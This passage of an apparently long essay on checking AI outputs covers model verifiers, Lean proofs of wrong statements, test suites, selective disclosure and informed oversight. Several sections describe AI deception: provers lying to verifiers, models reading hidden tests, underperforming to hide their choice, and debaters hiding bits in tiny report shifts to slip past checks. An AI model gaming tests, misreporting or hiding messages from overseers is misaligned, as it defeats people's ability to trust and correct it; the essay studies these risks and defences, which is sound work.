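| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears in these figures, but that was nearly guaranteed because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer, and its output matched that answer 99.8% of the time. The figures don't show that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers, and they report the verifier's average scores during training but not the share of correct answers it ends up accepting. The 22.3% may also overstate the tax, because the combined model had to write its proof without doing scratch work first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor result.

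The 99.8% figure covers only the final answer, so it is also a weaker result than the word "faithful" suggests. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver works out 126 for today, adds 42 and gets 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version lists the 42, works out the 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To accept the first and reject the second, a verifier has to do the missing addition itself. That is easy here, but on a problem the verifier can't solve, the missing step might be the one it most needs.

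A bad translation can't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, because the translator counts as part of the prover. At worst, the user misses a correct answer. A trained verifier doesn't offer this protection, and the translator learned during training what that verifier tends to accept.

### How many right answers a model verifier turns away

Off-the-shelf models can also act as both prover and verifier. In *Trust but Verify*, from May 2026, the prover backs its answer with three to five claims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

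Zhang and colleagues later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the Humanity's Last Exam runs used 513 multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
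| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA, the first two verifiers separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they withhold a third to nearly half of the right ones. The Gemini verifier withholds 81 right answers and five wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini is an extreme case in chemistry, where it accepted only 16% of the answers. All of those were right, but so were more than half of the answers it didn't accept.

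On Humanity's Last Exam, the outcome depends on which models are paired. Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge, which leads it to challenge answers it vaguely recognises and accept those it can't evaluate. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended its answers to Sonnet 4.6, accepted answers were only 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest. With the strongest pair, the gap was 27.9 points, but 41% of accepted answers were wrong.

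The rates are also unstable. The GPQA row for Sonnet and Haiku implies that Haiku accepted 55% of the answers and that 94% of the accepted answers were right. *Trust but Verify* reports 77% and 84% for the same two models.

These provers were defending their best guess. Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet defend a wrong option after telling it the right one, and Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% at which Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those mistakes cluster on hard questions that Haiku also struggles with, while the deliberate lies covered easy questions as well. A deceptive superhuman model would choose to lie on the hard questions.

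### True answers that nobody can check

Mathematicians have had to deal with many unchecked answers since September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a Lean version that a program could check. In October the company released 722 more manuscripts. Many had Lean proofs, but others did not yet, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026).

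OpenAI has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The 1,147-page proof remains unpublished. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. The delay does little harm, because physicists already assume that the theory is true. The result may well be right, but it is sensible to treat it as a conjecture until someone checks it.

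Users with more urgent problems have other options. They can pass the answer to a stronger verifier or a human expert, as *Trust but Verify* recommends for answers its verifier doesn't accept. They can ask the model for a weaker claim that it can prove, for example that the schedule has no conflicts on Monday. They can also use the unchecked answer as a lead when following it up is easy and safe. A chemist doesn't need a proof that a molecule will work if a harmless lab test will settle it. None of these options helps someone who must act today when a mistake would do serious harm, and that person has to do without the answer.

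People will be tempted to relax the verifier because they don't like losing answers that are probably right. Suppose an honest model gives the 59-check verifier 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right. A right answer passes each check with probability 0.98, and a wrong one with probability 0.95. If the verifier rejects any answer that fails a check, it rejects 662 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Anyone who looks through the rejected answers will find that 93% of them were right and conclude that the verifier is a nuisance. The obvious fix is to accept answers that fail no more than two checks.

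| Failures allowed | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 288 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 841 | 97.5% | 43% |

With an honest model, forgiving failures gives the user nearly three times as many right answers, and the accuracy of accepted answers hardly drops. But it also lets an adversarial prover succeed with 43% of its false claims, up from 5%. The user's records don't show this increase because the honest model rarely submitted a false claim. Forgiving failures is safe only if the verifier also adds checks, as in the version with 311.

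Letting the model revise a rejected answer and try again raises the chance that the verifier accepts a false one. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If each review has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, a prover that submits 20 false versions in turn can have a 64% chance of getting one through. *Trust but Verify* includes a variant with up to six attempts, in which the prover sees a summary of why the earlier ones failed. That variant accepted 75% of the GPQA answers instead of 57% with no loss of accuracy, though it also used a stronger verifier. Retries are reasonable for the honest prover that the paper assumes, but a deceptive one could use the five extra attempts and the summaries to get a false answer accepted. To allow 20 attempts and keep the total risk at 5%, a user has to cut δ to 0.25% for each attempt, so the evidence must reach 400 instead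 of 20 before the verifier accepts.

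## Whether the statement checked is the one that matters

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can leave its user with the wrong result if the statement it checks isn't the one the user needs. Suppose someone asks a model for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the next. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so a verifier with a soundness error of zero would accept it.

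The missing condition is that each number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. If the condition only required every number in either list to appear in the other, the routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, each input list has only one acceptable output.

Noticing that the second condition is missing is harder than checking it, which takes little computation. Once the routine has produced its output, the verifier picks a random number r. For each list, it subtracts every entry from r and multiplies the results. If the two lists contain the same numbers, the products agree for every r. If the input is 3, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 2, then r = 10 gives 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 for the input and 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 for the output. If two lists of three entries don't contain the same numbers, their products agree for at most two values of r, so choosing r at random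 from a million values misses the error with a probability of at most two in a million.

### What Lean accepts

Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe it as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, which is more than anyone can read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

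The kernel's acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so a user has to know what the code assumes. A Lean file still compiles when a programmer writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) warns that successful compilation alone doesn't show that a proof is finished. A file can also declare new axioms beyond the three standard ones, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Both problems are easy to detect, because Lean can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on.

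An extra assumption can be harmless if the user knows about it. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) presents a Lean proof of one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof assumes an inequality of Ramanujan, so anyone who accepts the inequality can accept the result.

Definitions take more work to check. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers. Suppose someone wants positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, which don't exist, but asks for natural numbers instead. A prover can answer 0, 1 and 1, and the kernel will accept. People usually notice a slip that makes a statement false because every attempt to prove it fails, but they can miss one that makes the statement easier because they get an accepted proof. A prover that searches for anything the kernel will accept is therefore likely to end up exploiting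 slips that make statements easier.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

This nearly happened with Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026. Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. But the Erdős problems website worded the problem vaguely, and it wasn't clear that Barreto's version was the intended one. Participants in the site's forum identified the version they thought mattered, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Aristotle produced a formal proof of it two days after the first announcement. Lean accepted both proofs, so people who knew the subject had to decide which one solved the problem.

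Careful experts also make mistakes when they write formal statements. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. Its version of Erdős Problem 707 was wrong for a subtle reason, as *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports. ChatGPT wrote the paper's whole Lean proof, but the mathematicians compared the formal statement with what they meant. They also proved several "consistency checks", extra facts that should hold if the two match.

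The largest test of how well formal and informal claims match is OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, looked at the 290 theorems that had Lean code and found that in about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code never states the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think that it did.

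The errors found so far aren't evidence against the kernel. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Because one mistake caused all three to fail, this is only weak evidence that the formalised results are safer.

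Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance shows that the claim is true, but the original proof is still wrong, and anyone who reuses its factorisation will get −1 instead of 1 at x = 0.

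The same thing can happen whenever a system keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in that loop checks whether the code still follows the written argument. If the argument is wrong, the system can only succeed by finding a different one. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, one lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. The main theorem therefore looks safe, but a mathematician who wants to build on the lemma as printed still has to check it by hand.

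Formalisation can also reveal errors. While translating *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) into Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol found gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), Aristotle repaired a gap in ChatGPT's draft, but the mathematicians noticed the gap only after the formal proof was complete. They had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to see how it avoided the problem.

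Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their claim is about the worst case, and for a single theorem a specialist can often tell what the writer meant.

Specialists can also disagree about this, as they have over Yang–Mills theory. In November the physicists on OpenAI's committee published the Lean code, about a million lines, but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They had checked that the formal statement corresponds to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, replies that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further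 properties of the theory. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, still calls the result a "very important milestone". A proof can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. Running the kernel again won't settle the disagreement, which is about what it should mean for the theory to exist.

### Fixing the statement before the proof arrives

A user can stop the prover from changing the statement by fixing it in advance. A tool called comparator takes one file with the approved statement and another with the submitted proof, and checks that the proof is of that exact statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. On the official Lean leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem before comparator automatically judges the solutions. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13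 million lines of Lean. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a comparator confirmed that the result matched the statement already in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics.

When a sound verifier checks the proof, people only have to read the statement, however long the proof is. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses definitions that mathematicians have relied on for years. A statement that a quantum field theory exists needs many new definitions, any of which could be wrong. The problems requested for the leaderboard should need at most about a page of new definitions, which avoids most of this difficulty.

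Some descriptions of Lean promise more than this. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for formalising long proofs, cites a Google DeepMind finding that only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and suggests that complete Lean proofs solve this problem. They would catch the solutions with faulty reasoning, but a correct answer to a misread question would still pass. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), on an earlier OpenAI release, more accurately says that the certificate lets readers trust the kernel instead of the model, but that a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the question that matters.

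### Passing the tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers rely on a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program behaved as expected on those inputs. If the suite for the sorting routine contains 200 lists, a program that stores the 200 answers and returns an empty list for any other input passes every test.

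Developers therefore try to keep some tests hidden. This works only if the model can't access them, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes could. The model can't look up tests that are generated randomly, but such tests can still miss errors. A routine that fails on one input in a million passes 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time, and one that fails only when the list contains a particular 20-digit number will almost certainly pass them all. Freivalds' check catches any wrong matrix product with a probability of at least one half, but random testing has no minimum detection rate that holds for every wrong program.

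A test suite can also reject correct programs. Suppose a hospital wants a list of patients with the most urgent first. Ahmed and Baker are equally urgent, and the test requires Ahmed first because the programmer's own solution happened to put him there. A routine that puts Baker first meets the specification but fails the test. However, if the hospital sees equally urgent patients in order of arrival, and Ahmed came first, the test is right and the specification lacks a condition. Somebody has to ask the hospital whether order of arrival matters, because the code doesn't show this. A maintainer may also have good reasons to turn down a program that passes every test, for instance because nobody else could understand or modify it.

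A proof covers far more inputs than a test suite, but it may cover fewer of the properties that the user cares about. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed its test suite and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original data, at every compression level. However, two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. A few tests of whether typical files get smaller, and whether the original zlib can read the results, would rule that out.

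### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptographers can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models, which score other models' answers. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like the hash fingerprints described earlier. It then sends each score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. This lets a customer check that the provider hasn't swapped in a cheaper model.

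The proof doesn't show that the score is any good. Liao and colleagues say they don't claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. Similarly, a company could give a valid proof that its model called 1,000,003 composite, even though the number is prime.

These proofs also need a precise statement. In a comparison on two small models, a generic proof that the computation was correct stayed valid when researchers made six kinds of substitution in the details of the surrounding service. A provider might use this gap to attach a real score to the wrong request. The *VRMaaS* verifier also checks these details, and it rejected every substitution the researchers tried. But the proof begins after the software converts the text into the numbers the model works on. Unless the customer does that conversion or checks it separately, the proof doesn't show that the score belongs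 to the text.

The proof also covers a version of the model that uses rounded arithmetic. This version and the original model ranked the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of the pairs the researchers compared. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

Proofs of this kind are most useful when the user already trusts the model that ran. If the verifier is a small model on someone else's computer, the user can confirm with such a proof that it ran as specified (premise 1), but not that it rejects false claims.

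### Who writes the specification

If the untrusted model writes both the program and the specification, it chooses which statement the verifier checks. For a sorting routine, the model could specify only that "the output is in order", write a program that always returns an empty list, and attach a valid proof. It doesn't have to be deceptive to do this. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and never prove that the two are equivalent.

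The model can still write the first draft of the specification, as long as the user approves it before relying on the proof. One way to examine a draft is to try outputs that it ought to reject. For example, if a program that applies the draft accepts an empty list as the result of sorting 3, 1, 2, the user can see that a condition is missing. Another way is to have someone else write a specification independently and ask for a proof that the two are equivalent. If no proof is found, the user has a reason to compare them closely. Even equivalent specifications may contain the same misunderstanding, so the second writer should preferably not be a copy of the first model.

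Many users can't read a formal specification. They could ask a model to translate it back into English, but as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone has to check that translation too. A deceptive model could describe the specification the user wanted instead of the one in the file. The user therefore needs a trusted person who can read the formal version.

That person also needs to know what the user wants. A programmer who reads Lean fluently can see that the hospital's specification doesn't set the order of equally urgent patients, but only the hospital's staff can say whether that matters. The staff may not think to mention some requirements because they are so familiar. Other requirements are discovered only when an output looks wrong to someone who knows the work, and when a superhuman model does the work, there may be nobody who knows it well enough to notice.

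## Omission and selective presentation of true statements

A user with the right specification can still end up with a false belief, because most decisions depend on several facts and the prover chooses which to report. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a treatment works. Each trial comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Researchers have run twenty trials, ten of them positive. The model reports five of the positive trials and omits the other fifteen trials. The verifier checks the five reports against the original data and accepts them because they are accurate.

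Each positive trial multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each negative trial multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A reader who starts from even odds and takes the five trials at face value arrives at odds of 1.75⁵, about 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. With all twenty trials, the odds are

1.75¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

which is a probability of 21%. The reader is nearly certain that the treatment works, although the full record suggests that it probably doesn't. The verifier has accepted no false claim, so its soundness is intact, and even a soundness error of zero would not have helped.

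The reader's calculation would be right for five trials picked at random, but the model picked these because they were positive. Suppose the reader knows there were twenty trials and the model would report five positive ones whenever it could. The report then shows only that at least five of the twenty were positive. That is almost certain if the treatment works and 95% likely if it doesn't, so the probability that the treatment works rises only from 50% to 51%.

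Economists have studied the selective presentation of true statements for decades. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) analyses a game in which a sender can make any true statement, however vague, but can't make a false one. One of its examples is a prosecutor who shows the judge only the evidence that points to guilt. A perfectly sound verifier puts a prover in the same position as the sender.

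### When silence counts as bad news

A sceptical reader can do better by assuming that anything the model omits is unfavourable. If the reader knows there were twenty trials and counts the fifteen missing ones as negative, the probability that the treatment works falls to 0.05%. A model that aims to persuade the hospital that the treatment works now has a reason to report the other five positive trials, because they raise the probability to 21%. The ten trials still missing really are negative, so the reader reaches the same conclusion as someone who has seen all twenty.

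Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general version of this argument in 1981, and later economists call the effect unravelling. Suppose a sender knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender can prove the quality or stay silent, and wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible.

1. If every sender stays silent, the reader's best estimate is the average, 0.5.
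2. A sender whose product is better than 0.5 gains by proving it, so all of those senders disclose.
3. Silence now means that the quality is below 0.5, and the reader's estimate drops to 0.25. Senders between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too.
4. The estimate drops to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on, until only a sender with the worst possible product has nothing to gain from disclosing.

The verifier only has to stop a sender with a quality of 0.3 from claiming 0.8, which a sound verifier does. Nobody has to order the sender to disclose anything. If this argument applied everywhere, a sound verifier and a suspicious user would be enough to make the sender reveal the whole truth.

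### When the reader can't tell ignorance from concealment

The argument assumes the reader knows that the sender has something to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye examined in 1985 what happens when the reader is unsure. Suppose the sender has learned the quality only half the time, and a sender that has learned nothing can't prove its ignorance. Some of the silence then comes from ignorant senders, whose products have an average quality of 0.5. The rest comes from informed senders whose quality is below some cutoff t, with an average of t/2. Ignorant senders make up half of all senders, and informed senders who stay silent make up t/2. After silence, the reader's best estimate is therefore

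(½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

A sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Every informed sender whose product has a quality below 0.414 stays silent, and the reader, reasoning correctly, estimates the quality at 0.414. The products these senders hide have an average quality of about 0.207, half the reader's estimate.

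The sender hides less as the reader becomes more certain that the sender is informed, but the improvement is surprisingly slow. If the reader is 90% sure, the sender hides everything below 0.24, and at 99% it hides everything below 0.09. The reader has to be about 99.99% sure to bring the cutoff down to 0.01.

The same thing happens with the trials if the hospital doesn't know how many there were. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that researchers ran only five trials and a 10% chance that they ran twenty. A model that has data from twenty trials, ten of them positive, can report five of the positive ones and look like a model that has data from only five. A sceptical hospital allows for this, and also infers that a model with twelve or more positive trials out of twenty would report them all. It still puts the probability that the treatment works at 62%, three times what the full record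 supports.

A public register of trials would remove this uncertainty, but no register lists the flaws a model noticed while writing a program. If a model reports no flaws, the user can't tell whether it found none or found three and left them out. The user could assume that every model that reports no flaws is hiding some, but would then also reject the program of an honest model that has nothing to report and can't prove it.

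Unravelling can also fail when the reader has only a few possible responses. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the buyer can buy slightly more of a slightly better product, so every seller gains by distinguishing its product from worse ones. Titova and Zhang point out that this incentive can disappear when the buyer's only choice is whether to buy. Many decisions about AI output are also yes-or-no choices, such as whether to deploy a program.

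Suppose the manager deploys a program only if its expected quality is at least 0.6. Every sender whose program is better than 0.2 truthfully says, "the quality is at least 0.2". The average of the values from 0.2 to 1 is 0.6, so the manager deploys. A sender with a program of quality 0.9 has no reason to say more, because the manager already deploys its program. Half the programs the manager deploys are below 0.6, and the manager would have rejected them with full information.

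Full disclosure is also a possible equilibrium of this game, provided the manager reads each vague statement as the worst case it allows. A user can adopt the same rule and treat "at least 0.2" as 0.2. This puts an honest sender at little disadvantage if it can easily prove the exact value, as it can here.

### What the model knows about its own answer

The general problem is informed oversight, which means getting an overseer to know what the model knows about its own answer. Paul Christiano illustrated the difficulty with an example about plagiarism, which Saunders discusses in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. A model has to write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library so large that the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books. If the model copies its analysis from a book in the library, every sentence may be true and well argued,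 but only the model knows which book it used.

The claim that the analysis is original has no short proof because it covers every book in the library, whereas one book is enough to prove plagiarism. The contract with 1,000 clauses had the same asymmetry.

The overseer can face this problem even if it is more intelligent than the model. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of a model that solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions and hands over only part of its grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the model's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any solution. Here the overseer can ask for the rest of the grid. In another example, a model produces pictures of cats that may contain hidden messages, and nothing the model adds can show that a picture contains none. A comment on the entry distinguishes these two cases and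 asks how an overseer could get the model to reveal the arguments against its own answer.

Saunders proposes to penalize concealment heavily enough that it lowers the model's expected reward, even if the overseer rarely detects it. The overseer reads a few random books and, if it finds the source the model copied, imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. If copying earns the model a reward of 1 and the overseer reads ten books out of a million, the chance of finding the source is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty must be at least about 100,000. Jeremy Bentham made the same argument about criminal punishment in 1789.

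This works only if the model understands the rule, because it will rarely be penalised. If it copies 10,000 essays, there is a 90% chance that the overseer catches none of them. Saunders also notes that the penalty may distort the behaviour of an honest model with incomplete knowledge of existing books. Such a model might avoid writing about Shakespeare, because its essay could accidentally resemble one of the many books about him, and write about an obscure blog post instead. If the model is unsure whether an action is forbidden, it will prefer actions whose faults would be hard to detect.

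The overseer also has to know what kind of evidence would expose the model. Plagiarism can be exposed with a set of books, while the evidence for concealment in general might be any explanation of what is wrong with the answer. Saunders considers drawing such explanations at random from all texts up to a certain length. Almost all of these texts would be gibberish, but a few might persuade the overseer that a harmless answer was forbidden.

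### Choosing among correct answers

A reader who treats missing information as bad news also has to know what the sender wants. Drug companies want their drugs to look good, so readers know to suspect them of hiding negative trials. A model might have an aim that nobody suspects, and the reader then would not know which omissions would serve it.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) illustrates selective presentation with a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The model proves that it is, but from all the evidence that would prove this, it selects the pieces that also suggest neglected maintenance. The verifier was never asked to assess maintenance.

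The formal version gives each interaction two scores. The task score, Φ, measures how well the model does its job, such as winning the debate. The latent score, Ψ, measures how far it advances its other aim. The model maximises the expected value of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on that aim, using only strategies whose expected Φ is at least a required level, γ. The other aim makes no difference if only one strategy meets this requirement, but if many do, the model can choose the one with the highest expected Ψ, and an overseer who looks only at Φ will see nothing wrong.

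A simplified version of one of their examples shows that a model can send a signal through its choice among correct answers. The model has to find any marked entry in a long list, and each half of the list contains the same number of marked entries. To signal "yes", the model takes its answer from the second half 60% of the time, and to signal "no", it does so 40% of the time. Every answer is correct, but after 100 searches, someone who counts how many answers came from each half can read the signal correctly about 98% of the time.

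Holland and colleagues then prove that a 2024 version of debate, called debate with cross-examination, leaves similar freedom. One model claims that a long randomized computation outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each step, it reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the protocol sets the bit to 1 with that probability. An opposing model can challenge any report, and the verifier then settles the dispute by sampling that one step many times.

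The models estimate these probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. The first model can use this tolerance to send a hidden bit by shifting every report slightly up for one value of the bit and slightly down for the other. The tolerance depends on how sensitive the computation is to errors. In the least sensitive case that the theorems cover, an honest opponent challenges a report when it differs from the opponent's own estimate by at least a third of a percentage point.

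If the model keeps its shifts below about 0.042 percentage points, its chance of winning hardly changes. For a computation that outputs "yes" with probability 0.70, the model still wins between 68.8% and 71.3% of the time. Larger shifts let the model send the bit faster but are easier to detect. For a shift of a third of a percentage point, the theorem limits the model's chance of winning to about 51%, and this limit falls towards 1% as the shifts grow.

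The information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the hidden information. If each step is a fair coin flip, a shift of 0.04 percentage points over 6.25 million steps changes the expected number of ones by 2,500, while chance typically moves the actual number by about 1,250. A reader who knows what to look for can then identify the hidden bit correctly about 98% of the time. Over 62,500 steps, the same shift changes the expected number by only 25, while chance moves the actual number by about 125, so the reader is right only 58% of the time.

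This theorem covers one way of encoding information and does not measure how trained debaters behave. A human judge would never notice such small shifts, let alone change their mind about the bridge. The theorem also concerns how much the transcript reveals, not whether anyone draws a wrong conclusion from it. The more direct danger is that another AI system reads the message. AISI worries that a model could choose plausible solutions that hide information for later misbehaviour or create weaknesses to exploit.

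As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent raise a second kind of challenge, against reports that are off in the same direction over many steps. The verifier averages the differences between the model's reports and its own samples over a window of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel in this average, so a steady shift becomes detectable. With a window of 256 steps, the check catches steady shifts of 0.042 percentage points or more, and with 25,600 steps it catches shifts a tenth as large. A model that stays below the lower limit needs about a hundred times as many steps to reveal the same information. A model whose shifts are large enough for the check to catch wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest model with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The check adds work for the verifier, which has to sample every step in the window.

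The check catches only steady shifts. If the model moved odd-numbered reports up and even-numbered ones down, and reversed the pattern to send the other value, the average shift would stay near zero. Holland and colleagues don't claim that their remedy keeps all hidden information out of the transcript. The remedy also can't help when the task allows any correct answer, as the search does, because no report is inaccurate.

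AISI describes a more general approach, which is to take away the model's choice. An overseer could require the text of a solution to have a particular hash value, so that most acceptable solutions no longer qualify. But the model can keep rewording its preferred solution until the hash fits, which takes about 1,000 versions if the overseer fixes ten bits of the hash. The restriction has to apply to the substance of the solution, and nobody knows how to do that for something like research advice. A model could also perform badly on purpose so that its overseers underestimate how much choice it has.

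Making the model choose at random might work for simple tasks. In the search, the verifier could pick a random position and require the model to return the first marked entry after it, but the verifier would then have to check that the model hadn't skipped any. Arbital discusses provable randomness for a similar toy problem but expresses doubt that the idea extends to very different problems.

### Evidence that looks independent

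A report can also mislead while including every result, if it hides how the results are related. Suppose the five positive trials are five analyses of the same patients, and all of them were bound to come out the same way. Each result is accurate, but together they provide only as much evidence as one positive trial. The probability that the treatment works is then 64% rather than 94%.

Even a small chance of a shared fault can greatly weaken the evidence from repeated trials. Suppose one laboratory processed all five trials, and there is a 10% chance that its equipment gives a positive result whatever the treatment does. Five positive trials then raise the probability that the treatment works to 70%. Ten positive trials out of ten would raise it to only 56%, because faulty equipment better explains that many positive results. A reader who believed the ten trials were independent would put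 the probability above 99%.

A user can become overconfident after seeing many pieces of evidence that share a hidden source, which AISI considers a critical weakness of relying on evidence that AI systems supply. Such correlations can also undermine soundness. AISI notes that the proof for one form of debate, in which one model argues and another estimates probabilities, assumes that uncorrelated pieces of evidence exist. If they don't, the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

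A verifier can treat independence as a further claim that needs support. For the trials, it could ask the model to name the patients, laboratory and data behind each result, and look for overlaps. Overlaps are much harder to find in arguments than in experiments. Two arguments that a bridge design is safe may both depend on an assumption about the soil that neither of them states, and a list of sources won't reveal it. AISI asks whether overseers could use the same oversight protocols to settle questions about independence, but that remains an open problem.

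### How well models notice omissions

News headlines provide some evidence on how well a model can detect misleading omissions. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 news previews, each consisting of an image and a headline that the full article supports. Half of the previews give readers the wrong impression by leaving something out. One suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article emphasises public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

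The researchers gave several open models both the preview and the full article and asked whether the preview was misleading. They also trained a small model, OMGuard, to compare the impression the preview gives with the one the article gives. The table shows results on 1,000 test cases for some of these models. A false alarm is a sound preview that the model called misleading.

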